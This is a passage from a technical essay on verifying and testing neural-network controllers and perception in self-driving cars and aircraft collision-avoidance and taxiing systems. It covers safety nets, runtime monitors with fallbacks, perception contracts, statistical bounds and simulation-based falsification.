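A less obvious assumption is that values stay within a certain range. Networks behave unpredictably outside the range they were trained on, so Teuber and colleagues let the user restrict the proof to a stated range, which excludes every run that goes beyond it. For the cruise control, the range ends at a gap of 100. If the vehicle ahead pulls further away and the car later catches up, the guarantee doesn't cover the time in between, so either another controller has to take over then or somebody has to show that the gap can't exceed 100.

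Engineers can build allowances into the envelope. If the car's designers assume that the closing speed may be 1 metre per second higher than reported, that full braking gives only 4 metres per second squared and that a step may take 0.7 seconds, the car may accelerate only at gaps above 27.4 metres. The proof then holds even if all three problems occur at once, but the car drives more cautiously. For a camera-based system, the hard part is justifying the figure for sensor error.

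### Using the network only where the proof holds

A proof that fails in part of the input space can still be useful if another controller takes over there. For the retrained cruise control, Teuber and colleagues suggest an emergency brake for the small gaps that the proof doesn't cover. Since their tool lists every unsafe region, an engineer knows where the network must not control the car.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a collision-avoidance system around this idea. They replace most of the ACAS Xu lookup table with networks and keep the parts of the table that the networks get wrong, which they call a safety net. The design works as follows:

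1. Divide the networks' input space into boxes along the grid lines of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table can give there, and use verification tools to find out which advisories the network can give.
3. If the network can only give advisories from the table's list, leave the box to the network. Otherwise, store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, check whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's entry, and if not, run the network.

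A fast but incomplete verifier settled most boxes in about 15 minutes. Slower tools, including Reluplex, took two to three days to settle the rest.

They prove agreement with the table, not the absence of collisions. They justify this on the grounds that the aviation authorities have accepted the table as part of the standard for ACAS Xu. If the table has a flaw, the hybrid system inherits it. This may still be the most practical choice for an assessor, because collision safety has already been argued for the table and the new evidence only has to show that the hybrid system still agrees with it.

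The demonstration covered only 304,000 of the about 37 billion boxes in the input space, with no vertical separation and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The researchers chose those speeds because they correspond to the worst case "most of the time". That is a reasonable start, but a certification argument would need to cover all the speeds.

Some of the same researchers continued the work in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022), which arranges the evidence into reusable argument patterns for a future aviation standard on machine learning. They warned that the standard was still a draft and that parts of their argument might have to change. Slides by Pagetti (2023), a co-author of both papers, still list the hybrid design among her Toulouse group's topics.

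The most recent version comes from the German Aerospace Center. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS that need no verification tool. The system rounds every state to the nearest point on a grid, as Bak and Tran's modified system did. The grid has about 2 million points for the horizontal system and 36 million for the vertical one, so a computer can run the networks on all of them and store the right answer wherever a network is wrong. The networks were right at 99.65 per cent of the horizontal points and 97.77 per cent of the vertical ones.

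Because of the rounding, this system gives the same advisory throughout the area around each grid point, whereas the original systems interpolate between points. The guarantee of agreement applies only at the grid points. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a full version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 54,000 here.

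### Simplex, and the case for not verifying the network

A fallback that can cover some of a network's failures may be able to cover all of them. The Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues adopt for the runtime part of their 2026 agenda, is based on this idea. A high-performance controller, such as a network, normally runs the system. When a runtime monitor detects unsafe behaviour, a switch hands control to a simpler, verified controller. In the agenda, formal verification supplies the monitor's rules, and testing helps set the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes.

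The car already has everything it needs to run the monitor, which evaluates the condition on g, c and a each time the network proposes an acceleration. If the condition is false, the car brakes fully instead. The proof for the envelope then covers the car with any network, so the car would not hit the vehicle ahead even if a random number generator chose the accelerations.

This is a serious objection to spending months on the network. With a verified monitor and fallback in place, a proof about the network seems to affect only availability, the share of time the system does its normal job without using the fallback. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reaches a similar conclusion about its own design. A better network makes the stored table smaller, but even the worst network the researchers trained would meet the certification objectives, because the table corrects every error.

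I think the objection is right for systems like this car. The monitor is one line of arithmetic, the fallback is a brake, and an assessor can examine both in an afternoon. A developer who has neither should build both before verifying a network. But the network's proof still matters for safety in several situations.

In Damour and colleagues' design, the check only tests whether the state lies in a stored box, and the list of stored boxes comes from the network proofs. It never examines the network's advisory, so if a verifier had wrongly reported a box as proved, the aircraft would get any bad advice the network gave there and nothing would intervene. The same is true of any monitor that decides by region, including the one that Clavière and colleagues proposed for ACAS Xu.

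Fallbacks also fail sometimes. Suppose a network proposes a forbidden action once an hour, and the monitor or the brake fails to respond in one out of 100,000 cases. That makes one crash per 100,000 hours of driving, or about one a day in a fleet of 100,000 cars each driven an hour a day. If a proof confines the forbidden proposals to situations that arise once in 1,000 hours, the fleet has about one such crash every three years. This assumes that the fallback is no less reliable in those rare situations, which somebody would have to check.

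The fallback can also be dangerous. The model of the car contains no traffic behind it, so full braking always counts as safe. On a real motorway, a car that brakes hard once an hour for no visible reason will eventually be hit from behind. Aircraft have no equivalent of stopping, and a second controller that takes over during an encounter needs its own safety argument.

Finally, a proof attempt finds a fault while the developer can still retrain the network, rather than when the car is already on the road, as a monitor does. Teuber and colleagues say this distinguishes their method from earlier work that used the same logic to supervise a learned controller during operation. The two methods work well together because Teuber and colleagues prove in advance the same formula that a monitor would evaluate.

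Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. An engineer at a process plant would probably have to build a conventional fallback anyway, and could then decide how much a proof about the network would add.

Neither the monitor nor the network proof protects against a wrong measurement. If the closing speed is 11 metres per second but the sensor reports 10, the monitor will approve the acceleration at 18 metres, and the proved network will choose it.

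## Judging perception networks: how much error the system can tolerate

A car that measures distance with a camera always has some error, because a perception network has to estimate the distance from each image. To complete the safety argument, someone must show that this error stays small enough. Verifying the network on its own would mean proving, for example, that its estimate is close to 45 metres for every image of a vehicle 45 metres ahead. That proof has no defined input set because, as discussed earlier, nobody has a formula for such images.

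Engineers can still work out how large an error the system can tolerate. That depends on the brakes and the controller, which they can describe with equations.

### Deriving the tolerance from the brakes

This division of work is an example of assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) put the controller and the plant in one part of the system, and the camera and the perception network in the other. If the first part meets the system requirement whenever an assumption A holds, and the second part always satisfies A, then the whole system meets the requirement.

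When A limits the perception error, researchers call it a perception contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract as a rule that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state. It must meet two conditions within a chosen set R of safe states:

- Correctness: from any state in R, if the controller receives any permitted estimate, the next state is also in R.
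- Conformance: in any state in R and under any of the stated environmental conditions, the network's actual estimate is a permitted one.

Correctness concerns only the controller and the plant, so engineers can prove it without looking at a single image.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 metres per second. There is a delay of half a second before the brakes take effect, and they then slow the car by 6 metres per second squared. It needs

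20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

to stop. The controller starts to brake as soon as the estimated distance is 50 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stands still. If the network overestimates the distance by 6.7 metres, the car is really 43.3 metres away when it starts to react, which is just enough.

The camera takes an image every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres in that time. If the estimate from one image is slightly above 50 metres, the controller has to wait for the next image. This delay reduces the tolerable overestimate to 4.7 metres.

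The limit only has to hold when the car is between 45.3 and 43.3 metres from the vehicle ahead. The car moves 2 metres between images, so it always takes one in that range, and it stops in time if the estimate for that image is at most 50 metres. Overestimating the distance to a vehicle 100 metres away by 20 metres is harmless. Underestimates make the car brake too early, which can be dangerous for other reasons, but they don't make it hit the vehicle ahead.

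The tolerance is partly a design choice. A controller that brakes at an estimated 60 metres tolerates an overestimate of 14.7 metres, but it brakes earlier than necessary on most approaches. If the car had to stop at least 5 metres short of the vehicle, braking at 50 metres would leave no tolerance.

### Why a small-perturbation proof misses the limit

Suppose the vehicle is 44 metres away and the network estimates 52 from a camera image. A tool proves that the estimate stays within half a metre of 52 for every image that differs only slightly from that one. The proof is valid and the network is locally robust, but the car doesn't brake. By the next image the vehicle is 42 metres away, and even if the network now gets the distance exactly right, the car hits it at 4 metres per second.

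If the network had estimated 45 metres for the first image, the same kind of proof would show that the estimate stays below 45.5 metres for all the slightly altered images, which is well within the contract. But the contract also has to hold for a van or a motorcycle at that distance, and for the same car in rain. The proof doesn't cover those images because they aren't slight alterations of the first. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how to derive strong guarantees about the system from such partial guarantees about a network.

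Researchers have tried to get around this by testing the network against a contract, by writing a closed-loop proof that uses a statistical bound on the network's error, and by replacing the camera with a learned model that a verification tool can analyse.

### What a taxiing aircraft can tolerate

Păsăreanu and colleagues automatically derived a contract for TaxiNet, the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

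They divided positions and headings into three bands each (left, centre and right) and gave the controller three commands (left, right and straight on). This model never violates a requirement when the estimates are perfect. They then let the network give any estimate and used a program to work backwards from the violations to the estimates that lead to them. Excluding exactly those estimates gives the weakest assumption, which accepts every network that would keep the modelled aircraft safe.

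For example, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned right by more than about 12 degrees. In the model, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left, and the contract permits all three. The network may wrongly place the aircraft in the centre band, as long as it detects that the aircraft has turned right. The program took less than a tenth of a second for this version, and 82 seconds for a finer one with 303 possible estimates.

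Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets the contract, because a proof would need a mathematical model of the camera, the light and the weather. They suggest using the contract to train and test the network instead. Their industrial partner uses the results to help write requirements for the network.

Test data suggest that TaxiNet would break the contract in the example above, which permits no estimate of a left turn. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the network on 11,108 images. When the aircraft had turned right, TaxiNet recognised this in only 52 per cent of images, while it reported a straight heading in 38 per cent and a left turn in 11 per cent. If the two studies divide headings at the same angles and the error rate is similar in the example's position, TaxiNet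 breaks the contract in at least one image in ten, and the problem is the network rather than the missing proof.

The contract may be stricter than a real aircraft needs. In the model, a single wrong command is enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway, whereas a real aircraft would often have time to correct its course.

In the second study, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore worked with error rates. They replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. For example, when the aircraft has turned right, the table gives a probability of 0.377 that the estimate is "straight". A program then calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. The calculation is exact, but its result is only as accurate as the table, which comes entirely from the images.

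The table treats errors in different images as independent, although low sun may cause errors in twenty images in a row. It also contains zeros, for example because TaxiNet never reported "left" for any of the 629 images taken furthest to the right. The researchers left such unobserved errors out when they calculated confidence intervals, but seeing none in 629 images shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is below about 0.5 per cent. The researchers point out that a formal proof could guarantee that such errors never happen. Such a proof about the component would be useful because the system analysis already relies on those zeros, but it would again need the missing input set.

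Miao and colleagues tested contracts learned from data in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where errors by the perception networks had led to safety violations. They used recorded errors to learn which true states could produce each estimate, and made the controller act on the most dangerous one. In the braking example, if the network sometimes estimates 52 metres when the true distance is 44, the car treats an estimate of 52 as 44 and brakes.

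This prevented the violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios, and the trips in those scenarios took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the true state lay outside the set they had learned. A system can fail in this way even when engineers have rigorously proved its contract correct.

### Putting a statistical bound into the proof

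A developer who relies on test data can use conformal prediction to turn a sample of errors into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Suppose the developer drives 99 test approaches, records the largest overestimate in each, and sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest. For a 95 per cent bound, the method takes the value at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that value is 4.2 metres, the overestimate in a new approach stays within 4.2 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Since the brakes tolerate an overestimate of 4.7 metres, the car stops in time with at least the same probability.

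The method can be used without knowing how the network works, but the new approach must be exchangeable with the test approaches, meaning roughly that it comes from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic.

The method gives no guarantee for the remaining 5 per cent of approaches, though they don't all end in a crash. A stricter bound requires far more data. To limit the probability to one in a million, the developer would need at least 999,999 test approaches.

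It also matters whether the bound covers one image or a whole run. If the bound has a 5 per cent chance of failing on each image, the risks over 20 images could add up to 100 per cent. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) therefore base their bounds on the largest error in each run, then use them in a reachability analysis of the kind described earlier.

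Perception errors depend on where the system is and what it is doing, so a single bound for all states would be too wide. For instance, images blur at high speed, and a laser scanner may work less well near a corner. Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions, calculate a bound for each, and share the permitted 5 per cent among the regions. They prove that the system then stays within the calculated states with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

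In the first test, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. One network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels, and another controls the engine. With seven regions, the calculated sets of states were about a fifth smaller than with the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time. In 2,000 new simulated runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 per cent of the time. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

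The second test used a model racing car with a laser scanner. At the same 95 per cent level, the analysis showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls during five seconds that include a corner. This is a small improvement on the 20 centimetres shown with the earlier method.

The proof covers the plant and the controller, including the hill car's control network. For perception, the result depends entirely on the calibration runs, from which Geng and colleagues calculated the bounds. They had trained the hill car's perception network on sharp images and blurred the images in the experiment, which they describe as a distribution shift. But the calibration runs contained the same blur. The result shows that the method can work with a network that performs worse in use than in training, as long as the calibration runs reflect this. It doesn't cover conditions that first appear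 after calibration.

The calibration runs must also use the final controller, because the controller determines which states the car visits. A developer who adjusts the controller must collect new runs even if the perception network stays the same. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in another taxiing study, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their network returns a set of possible positions, and the aircraft may take only actions that are safe for all of them. Restricting the actions changes where the aircraft goes, so images collected beforehand may no longer be typical. The guarantee they aim for also covers only one action and assumes perfect perception from then on.

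Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check on whether a safety guarantee still holds in new surroundings. Suppose data from one city show that a network detects between 97 and 99 per cent of vehicles, and engineers prove that a trip has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe at any detection rate in this range. The developer then collects images in a second city and calculates how likely it is that the detection rate there is in the same range. If this probability is 90 per cent, the developer can say with 90 per cent confidence that a trip in the second city has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe.

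If the second city is often foggy and the detection rate is closer to 90 per cent, the confidence drops towards zero. This shows only that the old guarantee is no longer supported, not that the system is dangerous, because a rate of 99.8 per cent would also fall outside the range. Peper and colleagues report that the check reliably distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones in a synthetic example and in the problem of the car between two hills. The check needs data from the new place before the system operates there, so it can't warn of sudden fog in a familiar city.

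### Replacing the camera with a network

The remaining approach uses an image generator to supply the missing input set, as in the taxiway benchmark described earlier. The verification tool then analyses the whole closed loop for every image the generator can produce.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to emergency braking from starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified only if the car stops short of the obstacle from every state in it, whatever images the generator produces on the way. For grey images they used an existing generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN). An earlier verification method by Cai, Fan and Bak had left some cases with this GAN undecided. For colour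 images they trained a world model, a network that learns to reproduce what a system observes.

| Generator | Verification method | Verified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

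The complete result for grey images took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. Most of the violations provide little information about the networks, because full braking, with the paper's figures, slows the car at only about 7.9 metres per second squared, which isn't enough to stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states, however good the perception.

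The world model also lets an assessor check which conditions a proof covers. The numbers that control its images stand for physical quantities such as lighting, and each has a stated range that the assessor can compare with the operational design domain. With a GAN, nobody can tell whether a proof covers dusk, because the numbers that control the images have no physical meaning.

The proof covers everything from the generated image onwards, but it applies to the real car only if the generator accurately reproduces the camera's images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. On a common measure of similarity, where 1 means identical images, the colour world model scored 0.82 on images outside its training set, against 0.49 for an earlier GAN. Those images came from a driving simulator and had only 32 by 32 pixels, so the link from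 the simulator to a real road has yet to be established.

The safety argument depends less on how similar the generated and camera images are than on how far the network's estimates from them can differ in the same state. A generated image could look right and still lead the network to estimate 45 metres when the camera's image would lead it to estimate 52. If the two estimates never differed by more than a metre, engineers could add a metre to the error assumed in the proof, and the result would carry over to the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues plot the estimates from both kinds of image, but a plot of test images can't rule out larger differences on other images.

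This approach also tempts developers to choose a network because it is easy to verify. For the colour images, the researchers replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. In about ten hours of computation, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original, but the simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres instead of 0.17. With a tolerance of 4.7 metres, the easier verification may justify the larger average error, provided that the largest errors also stay within the tolerance.

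### When the building block is a statistic

The braking example lacks a guarantee that the overestimate never exceeds 4.7 metres in the last images that matter. If a statistical bound replaces that guarantee, the conclusion about the car also becomes probabilistic.

The maximum failure rates of such blocks can also be added together. If the perception bound fails in at most 1 per cent of approaches, and the brakes deliver less than 6 metres per second squared in at most 0.1 per cent, then at most 1.1 per cent of approaches lack a guarantee. This holds even if the two failures tend to occur together, as long as both figures refer to the same kind of approach. But 1.1 per cent is high for a car that brakes many times a day, and the developer would need a great deal of data to reduce it.

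The contract is probably more useful to an assessor than many local robustness proofs, even when nobody can prove that the network meets it. It replaces "how accurate is the network?" with "how often does the network overestimate by more than 4.7 metres when the vehicle is about 45 metres away?". A test team can answer the second question and knows which images to collect for it.

How often a statistical bound on perception error holds depends on how common each condition is. Suppose the bound fails in 1 per cent of clear approaches and 81 per cent of foggy ones. If 5 per cent of the calibration runs were foggy, it fails in 5 per cent of runs overall, and the developer can correctly report that it holds in 95 per cent. In a month when half the approaches are foggy, it fails in 41 per cent, even though the calibration data included fog. A proof that covered foggy images would hold however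 often fog occurred. Neither kind of evidence applies to conditions the developer never considered, such as snow.

Conditions such as rain can change how much error the system can tolerate, as well as how much error the network makes. On the wet road in the earlier example, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so a controller that waits to brake until the estimated distance is 50 metres will cause a crash even if the network is perfect. Rain therefore requires a new contract as well as new perception data.

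One remedy is to analyse each environmental condition separately. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a probability model of perception for each condition, because a single model for all of them had given overly imprecise results. Separate bounds for clear weather and fog do not depend on how often each occurs. The car then has to recognise which condition it is in, and the developer has to show how reliably it does so.

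## Searching for system failures: falsification as the competing investment

A developer who can't prove that a perception network meets its contract can instead spend the same months searching for a system failure, such as a crash. This search, called falsification, needs a simulator, a requirement on the whole system, and a way to measure which of two safe runs came closer to violating that requirement. It doesn't need a formula for realistic images or access to the network's weights.

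### How close a run came to failure

Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic, the notation introduced earlier. For "the distance to the obstacle always stays above d", the formula is

G_[0,T] ( dist(t) > d )

A simulated run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but engineers can also calculate a number from it, the margin:

margin = the lowest value of dist(t) − d for any t between 0 and T

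If d is 5 metres and the car never gets closer than 11 metres, the margin is 6 metres. If the car comes as close as 3 metres, the margin is −2 metres and the run is a violation. Papers on temporal logic call this number "robustness", although it is unrelated to the local robustness of a network.

A few rules extend the margin to other requirements. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, "at some point" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two margins, and "not" reverses the sign. When a requirement combines a distance with a time to collision, the rule for "and" compares metres with seconds, so engineers have to choose a scale that makes the comparison sensible.

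The search works as follows:

1. Choose a scenario, for example a time of day, an amount of rain and a starting speed.
2. Simulate the closed loop in that scenario.
3. Calculate the margin. If it is negative, stop and report the scenario.
4. Otherwise, let an optimisation program choose a new scenario based on the margins so far, and return to step 2.

Suppose the margin is 6 metres on a dry road at noon, 3 at dusk, and 0.5 at dusk in light rain. The program then tries heavier rain and gets −2. A pass-or-fail test would have returned "pass" for the first three conditions, without indicating that dusk and rain were worth exploring further.

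In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used a genetic algorithm as the optimisation program. It keeps ten scenarios, mixes their values, changes some values at random and retains the most dangerous results. The researchers tested a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. They ran 80 searches of 150 minutes each. All 800 scenarios returned were collisions or near misses, and the system failed to detect the pedestrian in more than half of them.

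### Letting the system decide where to test the network

The emergency braking system has two very different sets of inputs. The starting speed and distance are just two numbers, but the camera image can take more values than any search could cover. Dreossi and colleagues therefore analyse the two separately. In the version they tested, radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres, so the camera and its network matter only beyond that. The method has five steps:

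1. Replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car meets its requirement. If the car crashes even with this network, the fault lies elsewhere and the search already has a counterexample.
2. Do the same with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe with the perfect network but unsafe with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
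4. Look for images that the real network gets wrong, but only among those the camera could take in this region.
5. Simulate the original system with those images. If it violates the requirement, report the failure. If not, update the region and return to step 4 until time runs out.

The car from the earlier dry-road example shows how much work this can save. At 15 metres per second it needs only about 22 metres to stop, so the radar alone is enough and missing the vehicle in the camera image does no harm. At 20 metres per second it needs 35 metres, so if it starts closer than that, it crashes whatever the network outputs. If it starts further away, it stops only if the network detects the vehicle in time, so these are the only starting points that require testing the network.

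But the two imaginary networks don't always cover the worst case. Suppose a car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian is about to step out. The car waits if its network always detects her, and if the network never does, the car is past the crossing before she reaches its lane. A network that detects her at first and then loses her makes the car stop, wait and set off just as she walks in front of it. The method would exclude this scenario because both imaginary networks handle it safely. The problem is unlikely to arise with a stationary vehicle in the lane, because a missed detection can only delay the braking. Dreossi and colleagues also describe a shorter version that omits the always-wrong network and searches every scenario that is safe with the perfect one. This avoids the problem but leaves more scenarios to search.

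For step 4, they used generated road scenes like those described earlier. They gave 1,000 evenly spread pictures to AlexNet, an image classifier, and interpolated between the results to map where it failed. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. The map was only approximate, since its predictions differed from AlexNet's results on about 9 per cent of 300 further pictures.

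They then simulated the braking system with a stationary vehicle ahead, starting speeds of up to 40 mph and starting distances of up to 60 metres. The requirement was that the car never touches the vehicle, so d was zero. They report these results for starting points in the region of uncertainty:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
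| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

A real distance can't be minus 24 metres, so the simulated car presumably drives on through the obstacle. The network's mistakes caused crashes in the first three cases but were harmless in the last three. When the researchers moved the vehicle from the middle of the road to one side, so that the network recognised it, the margins at 27 and 31 mph rose to 9.09 and 12.41.

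They also found an isolated picture that a second classifier, Inception-v3, got wrong. The vehicle in it was less than 5 metres away, where the system relies on radar, so the mistake made no difference.

Step 4 analyzes the component, and system-level analysis determines where to apply it. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, describes the method as "component-level adversarial analysis guided by system-level analysis". A verification tool could perform this step. Dreossi and colleagues point out that their framework could prove safety, rather than only find failures, if tools could verify the two simplified systems and then cover the whole region of uncertainty. For a neural network that processes camera images, someone would still have to specify which images belong to that region.

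### What a search found in a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network discussed above, shows what falsification can achieve with an industrial prototype. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane using VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios, runs them and records the margins. They described the scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for stating how likely each arrangement of a scene is. Their program varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. Boeing didn't tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they didn't know where to expect gaps.

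Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. Many runs started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers allowed ten seconds to reach the line. The margin of a 30-second run is 1.5 metres minus the largest deviation after the tenth second.

Finding failures didn't take a clever search. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and in 9.1 per cent of runs it left the runway altogether. The recorded margins were more useful than these totals, because plotting them against each condition revealed three patterns:

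- The aircraft did badly in the dim light of early morning.
- It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.
- It did badly on clear afternoons, although the runway was bright and easy to see.

The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the image shortly after noon. They repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

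They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network and not in the steering controller.

Finally, they retrained the network on the same number of images as before, drawn from their Scenic program. The share of successful runs rose to 82 per cent, and the share that left the runway fell to 3.9 per cent. When they chose the training images with a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than random choice, the shares were 83 per cent and 0.6 per cent. The crossing runway still caused failures, so they prepared another training set with more images from that stretch.

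A system that misses its requirement in 17 per cent of runs is far from ready for use. The improvement may also be smaller in other settings, because the same program supplied both the training images and the test scenarios. But the developer now knows three specific causes of failure, and nobody had to anticipate them in a specification.

### How useful these searches are to industry

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a car company to judge 17 studies on testing self-driving systems that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Sixteen of the studies generate dangerous scenarios, and only one addresses how to argue that testing is complete, one of the two questions the practitioners had rated most important.

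The practitioners thought highly of a 2025 method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still physically handle, such as a merge that leaves just enough room to brake. If the car crashes in such a situation, the system is at fault. This avoids the problem in the VerticalCAS results described earlier, where some violations would have occurred with any network. They also recognised a failure that researchers had produced in simulation by printing a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt. In the practitioners' own work, the colour of someone's clothes had sometimes caused a system to miss that person partly or completely.

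They were less convinced by attacks that change individual pixels, and doubted that some of the other generated scenarios were realistic. Many of the company's own scenarios are recordings of real drives that its engineers can't easily modify, so the engineers would have to build new tools to adopt some of the methods.

Directed searches don't always find more failures than random tests. A 2023 study had reported that a search based on reinforcement learning beat random testing of a self-driving system. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the comparison with 720 hours of computation. They found that the result depended on how the software detected collisions:

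| Method | Straight road | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned search | 6.15 | 16.35 | 5.45 |
| Random tests, using collision sensors | 6.20 | 15.35 | 5.30 |
| Random tests, using calculated distances | 1.70 | 5.50 | 1.10 |

The figures are average violations per four-hour run. The software missed many collisions in the random tests because the calculated distance came close to zero without reaching it. Once the random tests used the simulator's sensors, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many requirements they violated. Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the learned search to pursue one objective instead of several, and this version outperformed random testing.

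### When a search finds nothing

A violation gives the developer a specific run to study. If the search finds none, the meaning of that result depends on how the scenarios were chosen.

If each run is drawn independently at random from a fixed mix of scenarios, the earlier calculation for random network inputs also applies to whole runs. At a failure rate p, the probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Each batch in the ACAS Xu comparison had 1.5 million runs, so a developer who saw no failure in a batch could be 95 per cent confident that p was below 2 in a million. That bound would have been correct for the batches without a collision, since the estimated rate with shrinking vertical separation was only about 0.05 in a million.

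The bound applies only to that simulator and, like the statistical bounds on perception error, to that mix of scenarios. If all the failures occur in fog, and fog is 20 times as common on the road as in the simulated runs, the bound rises from 2 to 40 in a million.

The developer must also use fresh scenarios after every repair. If a batch contains three failures and the developer retrains the network until those three scenarios pass, rerunning the batch will produce no failures, but the batch is no longer a random sample for the retrained network.

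An optimised search gives no such bound, because each run depends on the previous ones and the program is designed to favour some scenarios. It can also miss a failure completely. TaxiNet performed about equally well along the whole runway except between roughly 1,350 and 1,500 metres, so if an optimisation program had started at 500 metres and made small changes to the position, the results would not have guided it towards the failure. Starting positions spaced 100 metres apart would have included at least one in the bad stretch.

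A directed search that finds no failures in the latest version of a system gives some reassurance, though not a failure rate. The result is more reassuring if the same search, with the same time limit, quickly found failures in earlier versions or in versions that engineers had deliberately damaged.

Subset simulation, which Song and colleagues describe in connection with another 2025 study, uses a directed search to estimate how rare failures are. It divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose one run in ten comes within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, one in ten of those comes within 12, and so on until the sixth step, a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and 1,000 runs for each step add up to only 6,000. The result is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, and it can be too low if the search misses one of the ways a crash can happen. The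 practitioners said they already use similar techniques, but that these work poorly when a scenario has many variables.

### Whether the simulator can be trusted

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) calls exhaustive real-world testing "costly, impractical, and dangerous", so most of the evidence has to come from simulators, which don't always agree with one another.

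Borg and colleagues ran their searches in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and then repeated each simulator's scenarios in the other. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road and no buildings beside it. Of the 229 scenarios in which the system missed the pedestrian in PreScan, only 78 (34 per cent) also led to a miss in Pro-SiVIC. Of the 236 scenarios in which it missed the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90 per cent) also led to a miss in PreScan.

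In 106 of the scenarios that failed in PreScan, the car and the pedestrian didn't come close to each other in Pro-SiVIC, so the two simulators evidently differ in how they model movement as well as in their images. The system detected the pedestrian in 171 of the PreScan scenarios but missed her in 38 of those scenarios in Pro-SiVIC. The only clear pattern common to both simulators was that the system did badly at 72 km/h or more. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator, although two simulators can share a mistake.

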